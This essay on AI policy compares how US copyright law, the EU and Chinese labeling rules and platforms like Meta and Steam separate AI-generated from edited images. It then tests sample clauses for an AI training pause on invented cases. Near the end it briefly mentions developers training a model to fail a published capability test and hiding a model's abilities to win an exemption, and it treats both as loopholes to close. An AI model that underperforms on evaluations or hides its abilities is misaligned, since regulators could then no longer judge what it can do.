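The same methods work on video, though time complicates them. An editor can supply existing footage, mask an object as it moves from frame to frame, or run a whole clip through a model at low strength.

Counting frames works no better than counting pixels. If an editor uses Generative Extend to add two seconds to a 58-second clip of a mayor at a meeting, the model has made about 3 percent of the frames. Those two seconds might show the mayor sitting still, or accepting an envelope of cash. If the editor instead uses a model to double the number of frames for slow motion, the model has made about half of the frames, but they may show only what the mayor actually did.

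## Tests that law and platforms use to separate generated from edited work

A pause on publishing generated pictures would need a way to tell them from edited ones. Copyright officials, regulators in the EU and China, and several online platforms have each written a test for this, though none of them did so to pause AI. They use different criteria to classify a picture like the lighthouse cover, which combines a photograph, a generated sky and a hand-painted boat.

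### Copyright and prompts

American copyright law protects only what a human author created, and it protects expression but not ideas. Anyone may paint a lighthouse in a storm, for example, but may not copy the clouds from another painter's picture. When someone applies to register a picture made with AI, the US Copyright Office therefore looks at whether the details came from the person or the model.

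The courts have settled only the easiest case, a work made entirely by AI. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture that he said his software had made by itself. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), the appeals court did not decide how much human direction is enough for copyright when a person uses AI as a tool.

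The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors. To show why, the office's staff used Google's Gemini to generate an image of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt gave detailed instructions about lighting and composition but did not specify the cat's breed, pose or expression. Gemini filled in those details and also gave the cat a human hand. When the staff ran the same prompt again, they got a very different cat.

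The office compares the user to a customer who commissions an artist. In a 1980s dispute over a sculpture, a court held that a nonprofit had not become an author by giving the sculptor detailed suggestions. Rewriting a prompt hundreds of times doesn't make the user an author either. In the office's view, each attempt produces another result by chance, and neither hard work nor picking the best result amounts to authorship.

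The office treats control as more important than predictability, which seems right. Photographers also depend on luck, and someone who leaves a camera in a forest can own a photo of a fox without knowing when it would walk past. The office's reason is that the photographer chose the camera's position, angle and exposure. Many generators let users fix the seed, a number that sets the starting noise, so that the same prompt produces nearly the same picture each time. The user can then predict how the cat will look, but still hasn't chosen its fur.

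### Copyright and mixed work

Most people do more than type a prompt, and the US Copyright Office protects some of what they add. The office registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book written by Kris Kashtanova and illustrated with the image generator Midjourney, before learning about the AI images. In 2023 it replaced that registration with one that covered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual pictures. Managing IP's *Weekly take* reports that the office accepted that substantive edits to a Midjourney image could count as human authorship. But it judged Kashtanova's changes to one character's mouth too minor to qualify.

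The office's late discovery in that case shows how much the test depends on applicants' honesty. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted as US Supreme Court declines* describes registration as more or less an honor system, because it is hard to prove that AI generated an image.

A person can also give the model their own picture. Kashtanova hand-drew a mask covered in roses, and an AI system turned the drawing into a realistic image called *Rose Enigma*. The office registered the parts of the drawing that remained visible, such as the outline of the mask and the placement of the leaves, but excluded the realistic shading and lighting.

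The office refused a similar claim from Ankit Sahni, who photographed a sunset and had an AI app redraw it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. It found that the result, *Suryast*, did not clearly show his photograph. Sahni sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates argues that his photo and choice of style are both directly perceptible in the result, and that it is unclear what the office would have him disclaim.

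The test of what remains visible makes a user's rights depend on settings such as the noise strength described in the previous section. The lighthouse photograph would clearly remain visible at a strength of 0.2, and the photographer would keep the copyright in it, but it might not remain visible at 0.9. Reasonable examiners could disagree about some strengths in between.

### Why 35 edits succeeded and 624 prompts failed

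Two well-known applications show where the office has drawn the line so far.

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Reed Smith's *How to navigate the distinction between AI-generated material and AI-assistive use* reports that Allen described entering revisions and prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. He then edited the picture in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it.

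Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, had more success with *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. He generated a picture of a woman's face and then used inpainting about 35 times to add or replace parts of it, including a slice of melting cheese. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture at first, but did so in January 2025 after he explained his process and supplied a time-lapse video.

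Keirsey's prompts were no more expressive than Allen's. But inpainting lets the user decide where each part goes and keep the rest of the image unchanged, while a new prompt for a whole picture lets the model rearrange everything. The U.S. Copyright Office says in its report that tools like inpainting can give users control over the selection and placement of individual elements. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI generated works* (2025) suggests that the page on these tools may be the most important in the report.

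Keirsey's registration covers only his selection and arrangement of generated material, while Allen wanted to register the entire picture. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Allen could probably have registered his own contributions if he had disclaimed the Midjourney image. It adds that the office has granted thousands of registrations for works created using AI.

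Allen sued the Copyright Office in 2024. He argues that it demands a degree of control from AI users that it has never demanded from photographers. Both sides have filed their arguments, and the case was still pending on May 28, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The court could be the first to decide how much human direction is enough, or it might rule much more narrowly and only order the office to examine Allen's choices more closely.

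Copyright in an arrangement gives weak protection. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* gives the example of Elisa Shupe, whose lawyer says she edited almost every line of a book that ChatGPT had drafted. Her registration lets her sue someone who copies the book as it stands, but probably not someone who rearranges the text. By the same reasoning, someone could perhaps copy the slice of cheese from Keirsey's picture and put it in another one.

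Prompting and inpainting are also harder to separate than these two cases suggest. If a user draws a mask over the entire canvas, inpainting becomes ordinary text-to-image generation. If the mask covers half the canvas, the user has controlled the placement of very little. The office generally won't register an arrangement of only two or three elements, but it decides case by case and doesn't say how many are enough.

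Under these rules, the photographer could probably register the lighthouse cover but would have to disclaim the clouds. It is less clear whether the rock that replaced the tourist would also have to be disclaimed. Commenters told the office that people had long used software to remove unwanted objects, and the office agreed that using AI as an assistive tool doesn't limit copyright. Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance Copyrightability AI Generated Works* objects that the office never explains why a tool that fills the gap automatically gives users more control than other AI tools do. The objection is a good one, because the model determined the shape of the rock just as it did the shape of the clouds. The office's best defense is that the rock is a small and unimportant part of the picture, but that is a judgment about the picture rather than the tool.

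### A different answer in Beijing

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man named Li was the author of a picture he had made with Stable Diffusion, which another user, Liu, had posted online without permission. The court agreed with American officials that only a human can be an author, but found that Li's choice of more than 150 prompts and his further adjustments showed his own intellectual effort and personal expression.

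Allen's work on his prompts would probably have counted for much more in that court, but its ruling does not bind other Chinese courts. Japanese guidelines from 2024 are also closer to Li's position than the American report is. The factors they list include the amount and content of the prompts, the number of attempts and the user's choice between results.

The disagreement has financial stakes. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, a hugely popular cartoon character that resembles a stick. Its creator used seven prompts in an image generator. Using seven prompts rather than 624 would make no difference under the US office's reasoning, but it could decide the case under the Beijing court's.

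A pause that used either country's copyright test would have the same problem. If several countries agreed to pause "AI-generated" art but let their own courts define the term, Li's picture might count as AI-generated in one country and human-made in another.

### The EU's marking rule

The EU's AI Act uses a different test because it has a different aim, which is to stop people from mistaking synthetic content for the real thing. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to make it detectable as artificial. It has two exceptions for editing:

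- The system performs "an assistive function for standard editing".
- The system does not substantially alter the material that the user supplied, or its meaning.

Article 50 took effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment gave generators already on the market until December 2 to comply with the marking rule in Article 50(2). Hogan Lovells' *The European Commission issues draft guidelines on the transparency requirements* gives the December date. The rule has therefore applied in full for only a few days.

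Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an edit no longer counts as standard editing if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its meaning, style or intent. The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July and planned to adopt them formally once translations were ready.

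| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Minor cropping and color correction | Extreme color or brightness changes that alter the message |
| Removing dust spots or red-eye | Removing, replacing or adding people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
| Blurring faces or deleting a background | Replacing a face or substantially changing it |
| Coloring a black-and-white picture | Changing a person's skin color or body shape |
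| Filling in pixels to fit a new aspect ratio | Making a composite that misrepresents people, objects or events |

Some of these examples fit the definition badly. The Commission says that standard editing does not involve generating new content, yet a model that widens a picture to fit a new shape has to generate whatever appears at the sides. Perhaps the Commission was thinking of plain sky or sea, but the same tool, and quite possibly the same click, could add a second lighthouse and so change what the picture shows.

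The exemption also applies to each piece of content separately. If a system can both generate pictures and make minor corrections, its provider must mark everything except the minor corrections. Adobe therefore can't get an exemption for Photoshop as a whole, and it is hard to determine automatically which edits qualify, partly because the software can't identify the person removed from a photo. Removing a tourist from a photo of a cliff probably doesn't change its meaning, but removing a politician from a photo of a secret meeting does.

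Adobe's safest course would be to mark everything made or edited with its generative tools. The marks would then no longer separate edited photographs from generated pictures, but they would still show that AI was involved. The guidelines count mixed work as synthetic content, so a picture can need a mark even if only part of it is AI-generated.

Unlike most pause proposals, this rule applies regardless of a model's size or generality, which suits a rule against deception. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* points out that it can cover narrow, single-purpose tools such as voice cloners.

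Only a film studio's final output needs a mark, so the studio does not have to mark material that it uses only inside its production process, such as a generated background that artists later paint over.

The rule's technical requirements are still developing. The Commission has a voluntary code of practice on marking and labeling, and SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* calls following it a simple way to show compliance. According to the law firm Covington, the draft guidelines of May 2026 endorsed the draft code's preference for several layers of marking over any single technique. The final guidelines let a company use one technique if it is effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems. A note in a file's metadata would probably not qualify as robust on its own, because people often remove such notes by accident.

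The provider's hidden mark is separate from the visible label that Article 50(4) requires on deepfakes. The person or company using the system must add that label, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

### China's labels

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, require hidden labels in the metadata of generated files and visible labels for services that could confuse or mislead the public, including face swapping and services that generate or "significantly" alter content. The rules therefore leave room for light editing, much as the EU's do, but they don't define how much alteration is significant.

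The Chinese rules are franker about uncertainty. They tell platforms to use different wording for three situations:

- If the metadata shows that AI generated a file, the platform labels it as generated.
- If there is no such metadata but the user says it is AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly generated.
- If neither is true but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected.

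A suspected label does limited damage when it is wrong. A ban would have no equivalent, because a platform can't "possibly" publish a picture.

Users can also ask a service for a copy without a visible label. The provider may agree if it tells the user that they are responsible for labeling the picture and keeps a record of the request for at least six months. An illustrator can get an unlabeled file for a client this way, and investigators have some chance of using the record to trace a fake.

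### Labels on platforms

Many cameras and editing programs can attach a record called Content Credentials to a file. The record is cryptographically signed so that software can detect tampering. It can list edits, such as cropping or color correction, and label the picture with a term from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. "Trained algorithmic media" means that a generative model made the whole picture, while "composite with trained algorithmic media" means that someone used a model to change or extend an existing picture, for example by inpainting.

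The composite category includes the lighthouse cover, a news photo from which the photographer erased a speck with a generative brush, and a portrait in which a model replaced almost everything. The category correctly shows that a generative tool was used, but not how much of the image it changed. That information is in the file's list of edits, which may be missing, since even taking a screenshot can remove it.

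In May 2024 Meta began labeling pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads "Made with AI", relying partly on markers in the files. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, saw it on his picture of a basketball game and suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it. The photography site PetaPixel reported that removing a small object with Generative Fill could trigger the label.

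Meta had treated evidence that a generative tool changed a file as evidence that AI made the picture. In July it changed the label's wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label into a menu if people had only edited the picture with AI, but kept a more visible label on fully generated pictures.

Moving the label for edited photos into a menu made it less insulting to photographers, but also less useful to everyone else, because few people look there. If someone added an envelope of cash to a real photo of a mayor, the warning would be in the menu because the photo was edited. The change may still have been right for Meta, since people soon learn to ignore a label that appears on ordinary photographs, but it did not give the company a better way to tell harmless edits from harmful ones.

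Valve, which runs the computer games store Steam, relies on developers' own reports rather than measuring images. Since January 2024, it has required developers to disclose AI-generated content on a game's store page. In January 2026, Valve revised the disclosure form to say that it isn't concerned with AI tools that only make development more efficient. The form covers content that players will see or hear, such as artwork, sound and writing, including marketing material.

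This rule is easy to understand and covers a picture whether a model made all of it or only the sky. But it has no threshold, so a studio that generated one poster on a wall may have to make the same kind of disclosure as one that generated every character. The studio can explain the difference in its own words, which is probably enough for shoppers. Like the Copyright Office, Valve mostly has to trust the answers it gets.

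### The lighthouse cover under each test

| Test | What it asks | Likely result for the cover |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Which parts did a person create or arrange? | The photographer can register it but must disclaim the clouds |
| EU marking rule | Did AI substantially change the content or its meaning? | The new sky probably needs a mark; the color correction does not |
| China's labeling rules | Did AI generate or significantly alter it? | A hidden label, and a visible one if the service could mislead the public |
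| Content Credentials | Did a generative model make or change it? | Composite |
| Meta's label | Does the file show signs of AI? | A note in the menu |
| Steam's form | Will players see AI-generated content? | The developer discloses it if the picture appears in a game or its marketing |

The answers are compatible because each test has a different purpose. The photographer can own most of the cover and still have to mark it. But none of the tests determines in general whether the cover is AI-generated, so someone drafting a pause couldn't simply reuse their results.

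### Judging pictures and judging models

The U.S. Copyright Office says that whether AI is merely assistive depends on how someone uses a system, not on the system's "inherent characteristics". A pause on training has to depend on the system itself, because the training run is the same whether a photographer later uses the network to remove dust or to generate a storm. Regulators need to know how much compute a laboratory plans to use and what the finished network might be able to do.

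A ban on training or releasing image models, or on running them for any purpose, doesn't need a test for edited pictures, because it can be enforced without examining pictures. A ban on use needs a test if it makes an exception for retouching, because someone then has to decide which requests are retouching. A ban on publishing generated pictures also needs one, and the finished file may be the only evidence.

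Existing tests would work badly for that job, partly because of the volume. The U.S. Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year, for works of every kind, and some need more than one round of examination, as Keirsey's cheese image did. During the deepfake scandal described earlier, Grok alone made 4.6 million images in eleven days, or about half a million every day or so.

Automatic tests are faster, but small error rates matter at that scale. Suppose that a site receives 10 million pictures a day and that AI generated 1 percent of them. Its software catches 95 percent of the generated pictures and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. Each day:

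generated pictures caught = 100,000 × 0.95 = 95,000

other pictures wrongly flagged = 9,900,000 × 0.02 = 198,000

About two thirds of the flags would be wrong. When Meta made this kind of mistake, a photographer got an annoying label. Under a publication ban, a newspaper could be unable to run a genuine photo on the day it mattered. If AI had generated half of the pictures instead, only about 2 percent of the flags would be wrong, so the same software could be tolerable on a site with many AI-generated pictures but useless on a site with few.

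A ban would also change which records people keep and share. Keirsey gave the Copyright Office a video of his work because he wanted it to register his image. Someone publishing a banned picture would have good reason to delete the editing history and publish only a screenshot. Honest illustrators would keep their records, so inspectors would have the most information about the people least likely to break the rules.

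Regulators can sometimes avoid the distinction by judging what a picture shows. The EU's ban on nudifiers covers both generated and manipulated images, so a court needn't work out how much of a fake nude came from the original photograph. A pause meant to protect illustrators' income would have to judge how someone made the picture, because the lost income doesn't depend on what the picture shows. The copyright test is a poor guide to that harm. If a publisher uses the photographer's cover instead of hiring an illustrator, the illustrator loses the job even though the photographer can register most of the cover.

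## Drafting a scope clause and testing it on real cases

A drafter who starts by defining "AI" will probably cover the wrong things. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, surveyed existing definitions and found most of them far too broad because they include programs that only play games. Some were also too narrow. Defining AI as software that achieves its goals, for example, might exclude a self-driving car that can't reliably recognize pedestrians. Schuett advises legislators to start from the risk and then name the techniques, uses or abilities that cause it.

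### The drafting order

For a pause, that means making six decisions in roughly this order:

1. State the harm that the pause should prevent.
2. Choose the layer (model, system or feature) and the activity (training, post-training, release or use).
3. Set a cheap first filter that spares most developers any further checks.
4. Add a test of what the remaining models can do.
5. List the carve-outs.
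6. Name who may change the filter, the test and the carve-outs, and by how much.

A bill that Anthropic has drafted and circulated in Washington shows how much a clause's scope can depend on the harm it names. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could prohibit a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Hardly any image generator would meet that test, so the bill has little need for a Photoshop exemption. The Grok scandal probably wouldn't have met it either, though it affected far more than 50 people. But the wording would work poorly for a pause on training, because a model that doesn't exist yet rarely poses an imminent threat.

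The layer and activity that a pause should cover also depend on the harm it is meant to prevent. A pause meant to prevent loss of control should cover the training of models, while one meant to prevent deepfakes has more reason to cover the release and use of systems, because safety filters outside the model affect what users can make.

Training compute is the usual first filter, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that treaty proposals generally set the threshold lower than national laws do. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute, which is an even rougher guide to risk than a model's abilities. Forbidding a training run is a high-stakes decision, so the clause also needs a test of the model's abilities.

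Before training, regulators would need substitutes for the finished model. They could test smaller models the developer trained the same way or, as in the MIRI treaty, copies of the new model partway through the run. They could also compare the plan with a finished model they have already cleared. An early version of California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, exempted developers who could show that their planned model would be weaker than an exempt one.

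### What makes a good definition

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, propose four criteria for deciding which models a rule should cover:

- Risk-tracking: how closely does the measure follow the risk?
- Resilience to circumvention: how hard is it to cheat?
- Clarity: can developers predict whether the rule applies to them?
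- Flexibility: will the measure stay accurate, or at least be easy to update?

The working group had already listed three more practical concerns: how early someone can apply the measure, how easy it is to calculate, and whether outsiders can check it.

Arnold and Bernardo rate compute high on clarity and resistance to cheating, and lower on flexibility. They also think it tracks risk fairly well, but they have the most advanced models in mind. Compute doesn't track the risk from deepfakes, and its clarity and resistance to cheating don't make up for that.

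Updating has been called perhaps the most important part of an AI policy, because any fixed limit will become wrong. It could end up covering large models that have proved harmless while missing small ones that have become dangerous. David Sacks has complained that the limit of 10^25 FLOP in Anthropic's draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out that society's defenses may also improve, which would be a reason to raise a limit.

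Somebody has to make those changes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let CAISI, the government's center for testing AI, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' abilities, or the resources used to develop them, grow. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If frontier training compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow eightfold in that time.

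A definition can also update without anyone amending the law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A pause that used this definition would, oddly, loosen over its first year. On the first day, it would cover any new model at least as good as the best of a year earlier. A year later, if nobody had released a better model, it would cover only models at least as good as the best one on the day the pause began. Other companies could therefore catch up to just below the frontier but no one could lawfully pass it, which may be acceptable.

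### Four sample clauses

These clauses are illustrations, and no legislature has proposed them.

- Compute: "No one may carry out a training run of more than 10^25 FLOP, or release a model trained in one."
- Output: "No one may train or release new or updated AI systems that generate text, images or video."
- Ability: "No one may train or release a new or updated model that can, without supervision, complete work that would take a skilled person a week."
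- Combined: "No one may train or release a new or updated model if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP and it can, without supervision, complete work that would take a skilled person a week. Training compute includes the earlier training of an updated model. This ban does not apply to models that can produce only images, video or sound, or to updates that use less than 15 percent of the original training compute."

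The 15 percent comes from Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, who recommend ignoring smaller amounts of fine-tuning.

### Ten cases

The ten cases below are the kinds of product described in earlier sections, but all the figures and abilities are invented.

| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier chatbot | 3 × 10^26 | Writes text and code; can work alone for a week |
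| Update to an old chatbot | 8 × 10^24, after an original 4 × 10^25 | Writes text and code; can now work alone for a week instead of a day |
| Small image generator | 5 × 10^22 | Makes realistic pictures of people |
| Large video generator | 2 × 10^25 | Makes realistic videos of people |
| Combined text and image model | 5 × 10^24, using a larger model's output | Makes realistic pictures of people; can work alone for a week |
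| New model for generative fill | 10^23 | Adds realistic people to photos |
| Upscaler | 10^22 | Enlarges pictures and adds fine detail |
| Background removal | 10^20 | Marks which pixels belong to the subject |
| Style fine-tune | 10^19, after an original 5 × 10^22 | Paints landscapes in one illustrator's watercolor style |
| Video world model for robots | 2 × 10^24 | Predicts what a warehouse robot's camera will see |

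A pause aimed at loss of control should cover the three models that can work alone for a week, while one aimed at deepfakes should cover the four models that make realistic pictures or videos of people. The next table compares those aims with what each clause covers.

| Case | Loss of control: should cover? | Deepfakes: should cover? | Compute | Output | Ability | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
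| New frontier chatbot | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Update to an old chatbot | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small image generator | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Large video generator | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Combined text and image model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| New model for generative fill | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Upscaler | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
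| Background removal | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Style fine-tune | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Video world model for robots | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Some of these answers are debatable. A background remover produces a black-and-white mask, which a prosecutor could argue is a generated image. If Adobe shipped the remover inside Photoshop, it would also be part of a system that generates images. Someone who thinks world models are a route to general AI would want a pause aimed at loss of control to cover the robot model too.

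Counting the mistakes gives:

| Clause | Loss of control: wrongly included | Loss of control: wrongly excluded | Deepfakes: wrongly included | Deepfakes: wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Output | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Ability | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Combined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

### Why no clause works for both aims

Only the combined text and image model belongs in both pauses. Five other cases belong in only one, so covering or exempting any of them is wrong for one of the two aims. Any single clause therefore produces at least five errors across both columns, and a government that wants to prevent both harms needs two clauses. The ability clause produces exactly five errors, all of them about deepfakes.

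To write the second clause, a drafter could replace the test of a week's unsupervised work with the ability to make realistic pictures or videos of real people. That would cover all four deepfake cases. It might also cover the watercolor fine-tune, because the adapted model can probably still make realistic people if asked. Adding a compute filter of 10^25 FLOP would defeat the clause's purpose, because it would then cover only the large video generator.

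The output clause covers every dangerous model, but only because it covers nine of the ten cases. It would look much worse with a realistic mix of cases. Pistillo and Villalobos report that Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's language model Llama.

Someone very worried about extinction might still prefer the output clause to the combined clause. In this test, the output clause wrongly stops six harmless products, while the combined clause misses one dangerous model. The output clause therefore does better if missing a dangerous model is more than six times as bad as stopping a harmless product. Scher and colleagues, who would rather set a limit too low than too high, might well accept that ratio. But outside this test there are thousands of harmless products for every frontier model, so the ratio would have to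 be much higher.

The ability clause scores perfectly on loss of control partly because the same ability was the test for which cases the pause should cover. The score also depends on everyone knowing what a model can do before anyone trains it. In practice, every developer would have to consider whether the ban applied, and some would guess wrong.

The combined clause gets one more case wrong but needs far less testing. Only three of the ten cases exceed 10^25 FLOP, and one of those makes only video, so regulators would have to test two models for their ability to work alone. Lowering the filter to 10^24 seems worthwhile because it would catch the combined text and image model, though regulators would then have to test three models and confirm that the robot model makes only video.

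### A general model sold as a creative tool

The combined clause exempts models that "can produce" only images, video or sound. A company therefore can't qualify for the exemption by hiding a network's writing function and selling it as an image generator, as described earlier, though someone still has to detect the hidden function.

Two exceptions in the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493* (2026) show why the wording matters. The bill's definition of a chatbot excluded any bot "used only for customer service", so a company could claim that exception for a very capable model by describing its job narrowly. The definition also excluded video game characters, but only if they were limited to replies about the game and could not discuss topics such as mental health or self-harm. An inspector can test whether a character meets those conditions by talking to it.

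The remedy is to make companies apply for the exemption and prove that they qualify. Arnold and Bernardo list the choices in designing such a process, including how much evidence to require, whether the exemption is permanent, and whether the company, an outside auditor or the regulator decides who qualifies. For a pause against loss of control, makers of image models below 10^24 FLOP could simply declare that they qualify. Makers of image models above that threshold could give an auditor access to the weights and apply again after each major update.

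The maker of a large video generator would have to spend time and money on this and trust the auditor with its most valuable file. An auditor could also miss a well-hidden ability.

### One product made from several models

Suppose a company trains four models for writing, coding, planning and drawing, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP each. Ordinary software passes each request to the right model. The product took 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train in total, but no single run exceeded 10^25 FLOP, so the compute clause doesn't apply. The combined clause doesn't apply either, unless a court treats the four as one model. They would probably count as four models under Sun and colleagues' definition, because each can work separately.

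A company accused of breaking the rule would argue that its components are separate. Sun and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system using up to three billion images, argued in a privacy dispute that its algorithm was a neutral tool, distinct from its database of faces. The company could continue operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case doesn't prove that the argument works.

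A drafter can prevent this by writing the rule to count the total training compute of all the models that one company trains, or pays others to train, for use together. The rule should leave out models that merely appear in the same menu, or Adobe would have to add Google's training compute to its own. Counting this way would require more record-keeping and lead to disputes about what a company intended when it trained each model.

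A company can also split training into stages. SB 1047's limit was 10^26 FLOP, but according to Pistillo and Villalobos, the bill apparently counted fine-tuning only if the original model had already passed that limit. On that reading, a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25, and stayed outside the rule.

Pistillo and Villalobos would prevent this by applying their 15 percent limit to the total of all fine-tuning runs. They derive the figure from research on how a language model's loss falls as its training compute rises. They treat a 2 percent fall in loss as the smallest improvement that is clearly not chance. To achieve it, a developer has to multiply the compute by:

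0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is a 14.4 percent increase, which they round up to 15. The combined clause covers the chatbot update because 8 × 10^24 is 20 percent of 4 × 10^25.

This rule's weakness is that the formula describes pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that can drastically improve performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that reinforcement learning has since become more important relative to pre-training. A small update that greatly improves a model's ability to work alone should therefore lose the exemption, even if this means testing some updates that turn out to be trivial.

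Distillation is another way to stay under the limit, and the combined text and image model in the test relies on it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for distillation reducing compute by a factor of up to about ten. Counting the combined model's 5 × 10^24 FLOP as 5 × 10^25 would put it over the limit. But the true reduction varies a lot. In one comparison they cite, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute for the same performance, a factor of only two and a half. A fixed multiplier of ten would be unfair to many small developers.

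### Carve-outs that grow

Arnold and Bernardo suggest considering exceptions for small businesses, some startups, developers of open models, cheap services with many users, and governments that provide social services. They were commenting on California's policy rather than on a pause, and they don't say that all of these should always be exempt. A pause that exempted every group on the list would do almost nothing to prevent loss of control, because a well-funded startup could train a frontier model and publish its weights.

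Each exception also gives other companies a reason to ask for their own. If photo editors are exempt, the makers of video editors will want the same exemption, and then so will companies whose editors include a chatbot.

Arnold and Bernardo recommend a purpose clause, which limits how far later updates to the law may go. One of their examples restricts future coverage to "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain", or to models that substantially increase a named risk. That wording would be a poor fit for a pause against loss of control, because an update could then cover the best image generator as the most advanced model in its domain. A better clause would prohibit updates that exempt a model able to work unsupervised for a week or add a model that only makes pictures.

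Carve-outs could also expire after two years unless the regulator publishes evidence for renewing them. Both remedies make the law more rigid. A regulator might discover a harmless kind of general model and have to wait for the legislature to exempt it, and small companies would risk losing an exemption every two years.

### Vague terms and long prison sentences

The Tennessee bill would have made it a Class A felony, the state's most serious class, to knowingly train AI to "provide emotional support" or to "simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms". National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) warned that this would criminalize mainstream features of virtually every major chatbot. The wording could arguably have covered image generators too, since a realistic portrait simulates a person's appearance, so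 an illustrator who fine-tuned a model on portraits might have risked prison.

The exceptions for customer service and video games might not have protected those products. They narrowed the definition of "chatbot", but the crime was training "artificial intelligence", which the bill defined to include almost any system that makes predictions or recommendations. A customer service bot could therefore fall outside the definition of a chatbot and still count as artificial intelligence. A court would probably have tried to give the exceptions some effect, but few developers would want to risk prosecution to find out.

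US courts can strike down a law so vague that people "must necessarily guess at its meaning", a phrase Schuett quotes from a 1926 Supreme Court decision. Tennessee's legislators removed this problem by rewriting the bill to require a study instead. The governor signed it on May 22, 2026, according to FastDemocracy, a legislation tracker. TACIR (2026), the state commission that must carry out the study, says the only chatbot bill to pass that session forbids a chatbot from presenting itself as a qualified mental health professional. Healthcare Law Insights praised a narrower bill, SB 1580, for targeting the most clearly harmful and definable conduct.

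Narrow wording can also leave out harmful systems. Tennessee's original bill would have banned a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to avoid friends and family, but the new law does not cover it.

The sample ability clause is vague in some of the same ways, because it doesn't say what kind of work or whose skill it means. A drafter could instead refer to a fixed set of tasks and a passing score. If the tasks were published, developers could tell exactly whether the clause covered a model, but they could also train the model to fail. Keeping the tasks secret would prevent most of that cheating, but developers wouldn't know in advance whether they were about to commit a crime.

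A reasonable compromise is to publish sample tasks, keep the actual test tasks secret, and let a developer ask for a binding ruling before training starts. Criminal penalties could then apply only to people who ignored a ruling or lied to get one. The regulator would need enough staff to answer quickly, since a slow ruling would delay even projects the law allows.
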